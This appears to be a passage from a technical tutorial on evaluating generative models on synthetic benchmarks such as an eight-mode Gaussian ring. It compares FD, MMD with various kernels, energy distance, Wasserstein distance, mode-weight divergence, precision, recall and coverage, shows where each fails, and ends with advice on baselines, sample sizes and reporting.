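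The table gives each generator's score on the true distributions, except in the last four rows, which use 2,500 samples. The column for real samples shows the average score for two sets of 2,500 real points, which a perfect generator would also get. Where that average is zero, the figure after ± is the standard deviation.

| Measure | Two real samples | Four alternate modes | Broad Gaussian | Uneven weights |
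|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, cubic kernel | 0 ± 0.0013 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel (width 0.5) | 0 ± 0.0004 | 0.052 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| Energy distance | 0 ± 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Squared W2 | 0.03 | 0.293 | 0.26 | 0.234 |
| Divergence of mode weights | 0.003 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Modes covered | 8 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 8 |
| High-quality samples | 98.9% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 98.9% |
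| Precision | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Recall | near 1 | 0.5 | near 1 | near 1 |

The Gaussian-kernel MMD, the energy distance and W2 detect all three faults, but their values don't identify which fault a generator has. The measures in the last four rows distinguish lost modes from bad samples but don't detect the uneven weights.

### Comparing the weights of the modes

If the mode centres are known, an experimenter can assign each generated sample to its nearest centre and compare the resulting shares with the real ones. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, reported the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence of these shares,

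$$\sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where q_i is the generated share of mode i and p_i is the real share. For the generator with four alternate modes, each q_i is either 1/4 or 0 and each p_i is 1/8, so the divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.693. It costs almost nothing to compute.

The order of the two distributions matters. If p and q are swapped, the formula divides by zero when the generator misses a mode, and the result is infinite. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets*, describe the same asymmetry in training. Minimizing the divergence of the data from the model pushes a generator to cover every mode, even if it produces some bad samples, while minimizing the reverse divergence allows it to cover only a few.

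PacGAN is a GAN whose discriminator sees several samples at once, which makes a lack of variety easier to detect. On the 25-mode grid, ALI covered 24.1 modes on average and PacGAN with four samples at a time covered 24.8, a small difference, but their divergences were 0.14 and 0.04. On the ring, the original GAN covered 6.3 modes with a divergence of 0.45. Losing that many modes and covering the rest evenly would give a divergence of only about 0.25, so the covered modes must also have had quite unequal shares, which the mode count does not show.

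The divergence fails on the broad Gaussian, which scatters points evenly in every direction. Each mode is the nearest one for an eighth of the points, so the divergence is zero even though 99.7% of them are useless. Discarding samples far from every centre avoids this, but then a generator that hits no mode has no score. This happened in two runs of one baseline, which Lin and colleagues left out of its average.

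Dividing the plane into cells and comparing the share of points in each does not require knowing the modes' centres. Lee and Lee (2020) used this approach in *Mode Penalty Generative Adversarial Network with adapted Auto-encoder* because they thought that counting covered modes and high-quality samples was not enough to judge how well the samples match the whole distribution. They compared the shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. On their ring, Unrolled GAN and VEEGAN both covered all eight modes, but Unrolled GAN had 30.9% high-quality samples and a divergence of 0.25, while VEEGAN had 60.4% and 0.19.

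The generator with four alternate modes would score 0.22 with natural logarithms and cells large enough to hold a whole mode. If Lee and Lee used the same conventions, that score would fall between those of two generators with the opposite fault. Cells this large hide errors within a mode, but small cells contain so few points that two samples of real data look different.

### Measuring transport directly

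The FD never exceeds the squared W2 between the full distributions (Gelbrich's bound), so an obvious remedy is to compute W2 itself. W2 requires no centres or settings, and it gives 0.293 for the generator with four alternate modes.

W2 has a much larger sampling error than the FD. Two sets of 2,500 real points almost never split among the eight modes in the same proportions, and each surplus point has to be matched to a point in another mode. A difference of one percentage point in a mode's share hardly affects the mean and covariance, but every point that moves to the next mode contributes a squared distance of 0.586. By a rough calculation, the squared W2 between two such sets averages 0.03, about 30 times the FD's baseline. It varies inversely with the square root of the sample size, so with 100 points a side it would be about 0.15, half the score of a generator that loses four modes.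 Exact computation is also slow, because standard algorithms for matching two equal sets take time that grows roughly with the cube of their size.

W2 also weights errors oddly for a measure of sample quality. The broad Gaussian scores slightly better (0.26) than the generator with four perfect modes (0.293). Stray points raise W2 sharply because it squares distances. If an otherwise perfect generator sent 1% of its samples to a spot 10 units from the centre, its squared W2 would be about 0.8. If a generator produced only the exact centre of each mode, with no spread, its squared W2 would be 0.0002, far below the sampling error.

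Berthet and colleagues avoid the slow matching in MIND by projecting both sets onto random directions. In one dimension, the best coupling pairs the sorted values, so each direction needs only two sorts. MIND averages the squared distances over many directions, and Berthet and colleagues recommend about 5,000 samples for images, where FID usually takes 50,000. On the ring, the average over all directions is about 0.050 for the generator that produces only four alternate modes, against roughly 0.008 for two real samples of 2,500. The distance along a single direction can be zero even when modes are missing. This happens along a line at 22.5 degrees to the horizontal, where the four modes and the full eight have the same projection (up to the tiny width of the modes).

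Mixture-based distances keep the FD's formula but apply it to smaller pieces. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* proposes a measure called WaM, which works in three steps:

1. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to each set of samples.
2. Compute the FD between every real component and every generated one.
3. Find the cheapest way to move the real components' weights onto the generated ones, using those FDs as the costs.

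With one component per set, the result is the ordinary FD, so the generator with four alternate modes scores zero. If the fit finds all eight real modes and all four generated ones, the components have equal widths, so the FD between any two is the squared distance between their centres, and the result is again 0.293. The result is never lower than the squared W2 between the two fitted mixtures, because it is a minimum over only those couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures.

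The user has to choose the number of components, and the fitting algorithm may not find a good solution. Suppose it fits one real sample of the ring correctly, but in a second real sample covers two neighbouring modes with one wide component and puts the spare component on a third mode. A perfect generator would then score about 0.07. The paper used 15 components for Inception features, a number chosen by balancing fit against complexity. With 20 components, fitting took about 100 seconds and computing the distance another 60, compared with about 20 seconds for FID. The paper also took the logarithm of every feature first, which is impossible on the ring because some coordinates are negative.

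WaM is high even between two sets of real photographs. Its square was 237 between ImageNet's training and validation photographs, compared with 378 for images from the GAN BigGAN. The corresponding FIDs were 3.7 and 55.7. The paper presents WaM as less sensitive than FID to invisible changes because, when the validation photographs were altered, FID rose by a factor of 12.7 and squared WaM by a factor of only 1.2. But the same absolute increase produces a smaller ratio when the starting score is higher, so these ratios may exaggerate the difference in sensitivity.

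### Maximum mean discrepancy, and why the kernel matters

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities. A kernel k(x, y) gives the similarity of two points, and the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y),$$

where X and X' are independent real points and Y and Y' are independent generated ones. The Gaussian kernel is

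$$k(x, y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x - y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

with a width σ that the user chooses. As Bińkowski and colleagues explain, this kernel is characteristic, meaning that the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

With σ = 0.5, two points in the same mode of the ring have a similarity of about 1, points in neighbouring modes 0.31, and points two modes apart 0.018. The average similarity is 0.207 between two real points, and also between a real point and one from the generator with four alternate modes. Between two generated points it is 0.259, because they share a mode twice as often as two real points do. The squared MMD is 0.207 + 0.259 − 2 × 0.207, or about 0.052.

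The separate averages are more informative than the total. Generated points that are more alike than real points suggest lost variety. The broad Gaussian has an average of 0.200, slightly below the real data's. Chen builds on this difference in ZID, which reports an overall score and also whether the generated set is too concentrated or too spread out, when the evidence is clear. The FD and MMD can't distinguish these two cases because their values stay the same when the real and generated sets are swapped.

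An unbiased estimate of the squared MMD leaves out the comparison of each point with itself. It averages zero for a perfect generator, so single estimates can be negative. With 2,500 points in each set, its standard deviation on the ring is about 0.0004, so the score of 0.052 is far too large to be sampling noise. Even with 100 points in each set, the standard deviation is only about 0.009. The estimate compares every pair of points, which takes about 12.5 million comparisons at the larger size, but a computer does this quickly.

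Now replace the Gaussian kernel with the cubic one that the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies to Inception features,

$$k(x, y) = \Big(\frac{x \cdot y}{d} + 1\Big)^3,$$

where d is the number of dimensions. On the ring's raw coordinates, d is 2. Multiplying out the cube gives products of at most three coordinates of x with the same products for y. The MMD therefore depends only on the averages of such products, the moments up to the third order.

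The generator with four alternate modes matches the target in all these moments. The FD of zero already implies that the means and second moments match. Both the square and the octagon look the same when turned by 180 degrees, so every product of three coordinates averages to zero for both. Giving all the modes the same small width doesn't change this. The squared MMD is therefore exactly zero, as it is for the broad Gaussian and the uneven weights. Chen gives another symmetrical pair of distributions in the plane for which both the FD and the MMD with KID's kernel are zero.

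The full ring and the square with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) first differ in their fourth moments. The fourth power of the first coordinate averages 3/8 on the ring and 1/2 on the square. Raising the kernel's exponent from 3 to 4 therefore gives a squared MMD of 1/128, about 0.008. The new kernel still fails on a ring of ten modes, where a generator that covers five alternate modes matches every moment up to the fourth order and so has a squared MMD of zero.

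With small samples, KID can miss even differences that it can detect in principle. In Chen's simulations with 100 dimensions and 100 samples, a test based on KID detected the difference in fewer than a quarter of the trials when the generator's spread was 5% to 25% too small.

A Gaussian kernel can also fail if it is too wide. The next table shows the squared MMD for the generator with four alternate modes, and its standard deviation for a perfect generator with 2,500 points in each sample.

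| Kernel width σ | Squared MMD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.122 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 |
| 1.41 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

The last width is the median distance between all the points in the pooled sets, a common choice. At that width the fault can't be distinguished from noise. The kernel is still characteristic, but it is so smooth that the fourth moments barely affect the result. ZID uses the median width and adds a second Gaussian kernel at 0.175 times the median. On this ring the second width is about 0.25, which makes the fault obvious.

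A narrow kernel has the opposite weakness, since it gives all distant points the same low similarity. With a width of 0.5, the squared MMD is about 0.41 whether a perfect ring is moved 10 or 100 units to the right, while the FD rises from 100 to 10,000.

The energy distance doesn't require choosing a kernel width. It is the average distance between a real and a generated point, minus half the average distance between two real points, minus half the average distance between two generated points. Bińkowski and colleagues note that it is an MMD with a particular characteristic kernel. The energy distance is 0.024 for the generator with four alternate modes, about 65 times its standard deviation for a perfect generator, and it keeps growing as the ring moves further away. It would still miss a generator whose modes have shrunk to points, because the modes are already so narrow.

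*Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks (2026)* reports FID and MMDs with three kernels for the same image models. The rank correlation with FID was about 0.8 for both the linear kernel, which compares only means, and the Gaussian kernel. It was 0.0 for a quadratic kernel, although that kernel uses means and second moments, as the FD does. These figures are weak evidence, according to the paper, because they pool results from different datasets. Still, two measures that use the same moments can rank models differently.

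### Precision and recall

To compute precision, a program usually draws a circle (or, in higher dimensions, a ball) around each real point, reaching to its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated points that fall in at least one of these circles. Recall is the same calculation with the real and generated points swapped, so it is the share of real points that fall in circles around generated points. The user must choose the number of neighbours.

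The generator with four alternate modes has a precision close to 1 and a recall of about 0.5, because its samples are realistic but cover only about half of the real data. With 2,500 real points, the random error in that recall is about 0.01. The broad Gaussian has a precision near 0 but a recall near 1, because its points are sparse, so their circles are large and cover the real modes almost completely.

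Coverage corrects this by drawing the circles around real points and counting how many contain a generated point. These circles are tiny, so the broad Gaussian's coverage is close to zero. The uneven weights would also lower coverage, to about 0.8 with five neighbours, while recall would stay above 0.9.

A single outlier can inflate precision. Suppose the real points from the ring include one faulty point at (10, 0). Its nearest neighbours are about 9 units away, so its circle has a radius of about 9. If a generator put the whole ring 5 units too far to the right, every sample would fall inside that circle and precision would be 1. Density, the counterpart of coverage, counts how many circles contain each generated point and divides by the number of neighbours. With five neighbours, the misplaced ring would have a density of 0.2, which is low enough to suggest a problem.

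*Position* tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures on 14 artificial problems and concluded that all of them are flawed. For each problem, the paper fixed in advance what a sensible measure should do and used a program to check whether each one passed.

In its test where one wide Gaussian stands in for two real modes, the separation μ of the real modes rises from 0 to 5, and the synthetic Gaussian widens with it. Each set has 1,000 points, in 1, 8 or 64 dimensions. Fidelity should fall as the modes separate, because more synthetic points land where there are no real ones. Diversity may stay level, since the wide Gaussian still reaches both modes, or fall, since few of its points land in them. The paper accepts either result but requires a measure to show the same one in all three settings.

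All six fidelity measures passed and all six diversity measures failed. When μ is zero, the two distributions are identical and every measure should be close to 1, but only density, coverage, precision cover and recall cover were. The diversity failures are less serious than they sound, because a measure that stays level in one dimension and falls in 64 fails even if both results are defensible.

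The paper's tests of lost modes are closer to the ring. They start with ten Gaussians and remove up to nine from the synthetic data, one at a time in one test and by shrinking all nine together in the other. Of the diversity measures, only coverage and a probabilistic version of recall gave sensible results in both. But coverage failed another test in the plane, where a generator covers all five real modes and then adds up to five invented ones, probably because the invented modes take samples away from the real ones and leave more of the real circles empty.

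*Position* advises against using any of these measures to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms, and recommends checking how they change with dataset size. That advice is easy to follow on a ring, where the right answer is known.

### Training a model to do the comparison

A freshly trained discriminator can also compare two sets of samples. In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) hold the generator fixed, train a discriminator against it, and measure what they call the minimax loss on separate test data. This requires no mode centres or kernel, but the user has to choose a network and decide how long to train it.

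With Grnarova and colleagues' version of the GAN objective, a perfect generator has a loss of −log 2, or −0.693. Against the best possible discriminator, the generator with four alternate modes would have a loss of about −0.477. On a ring, a spiral and a grid, they found that the loss tended to fall as the generator covered more modes and produced more samples close to those modes.

The measure depends on the quality of the discriminator. If the discriminator's output depended only on a quadratic function of the coordinates, it could do no better than guess against the generator with four alternate modes, and the loss would be −0.693. Cubic functions wouldn't help either, for the same reason that KID's kernel gives zero. A neural network can tell the two distributions apart, but if training stops too early, the generator looks better than it is.

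To compute their likelihood-based measure, FLD+, Jeevan and colleagues train a model of the real data, divide the average log-likelihood of the generated samples by that of the real ones, and take the exponential. FLD+ doesn't detect lost modes. All eight modes of the ring have the same shape and weight, so a generator that produces only one of them, with the right width, has exactly the same average log-likelihood as the real data. FLD+ was designed for image features, and its ratio can also mislead on small datasets because log-likelihoods change with the units. On the standard ring, the average log-likelihood of the real data is positive, which reverses the meaning of the score.

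### What to report on a small benchmark

No single row of the first table is enough, but a few cheap measures together cover all three faults. For a ring or grid with known centres, a reasonable set is:

- the share of high-quality samples, which exposes the broad Gaussian;
- the reverse divergence of the mode weights, which exposes lost modes and uneven weights;
- the variance of the samples around their nearest centre, compared with the true variance, which exposes modes that have shrunk to points;
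- the energy distance, or an MMD with a stated Gaussian width, to catch anything that the other three don't look for.

The number of modes covered is worth adding, with the rule for counting a mode, so that results can be compared with older papers. The FD can also go in the table, since it takes little compute and changes sharply when the whole set of samples shifts. If the mode centres are unknown, precision and coverage can replace the first three measures.

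For the standard ring, 2,500 samples are plenty for every measure except W2. The grid needs about 10,000, so that the FD between two sets of real samples falls below the FD caused by losing the centre mode. Every method in a table should use the same number of samples.

The number of training runs matters more. Lin and colleagues averaged ten runs and gave standard errors, which is better practice than in most papers. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference between methods. Welfert and colleagues' two GANs covered all eight modes in 46% and 87% of their runs, and 20 runs of each would usually reveal a difference that large. For two methods with success rates of 45% and 55%, even 200 runs of each would give only modest evidence of a difference. The share of runs that fail should be reported with the average, because a mean of six modes could come from runs that all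 find six or from a mixture of successes and collapses.

Papers should also give the centres, widths and weights of the modes, and say whether they rescaled the coordinates. Nguyen and colleagues used a ring of eight Gaussians with radius 2 and variance 0.02. Its neighbouring modes are about 11 standard deviations apart, compared with 77 on the standard ring, so the two benchmarks differ even though they share a name. A kernel of width 0.5 acts on this ring like one of width 0.25 on the standard ring, so papers should state the kernel's width relative to the distance between neighbouring modes. They should also divide the FD by the total variance of the real data.

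Every distance needs a baseline, which is the distance between two separate real samples of the same size as the generated one. This is easy to get on a synthetic dataset, because the experimenter can draw new real samples and repeat the comparison a hundred times. For the ring with 2,500 points in each sample, the FD between real samples averages 0.001 and exceeds 0.0026 in about one comparison in 20. A generator's FD of 0.002 is therefore no evidence of a fault, and the difference between 0.001 and 0.002 is no reason to prefer one generator over another.

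If real samples are limited, a permutation test can do the same job. It pools the real and generated points, shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the measure after each shuffle. Chen counts how often a shuffled score is at least as large as the original, adds one, and divides by the number of shuffles plus one. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The test shows whether a difference is larger than expected by chance, but it can't make up for a measure whose true value is zero even though the distributions differ.

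An FD far below the baseline is also suspicious, because it suggests that the generator has matched random variation in the reference sample. When Chen adjusted 2,500 two-humped feature vectors to match one set of real ones, their FD from that set was 0.003, compared with 19.5 for fresh real features.
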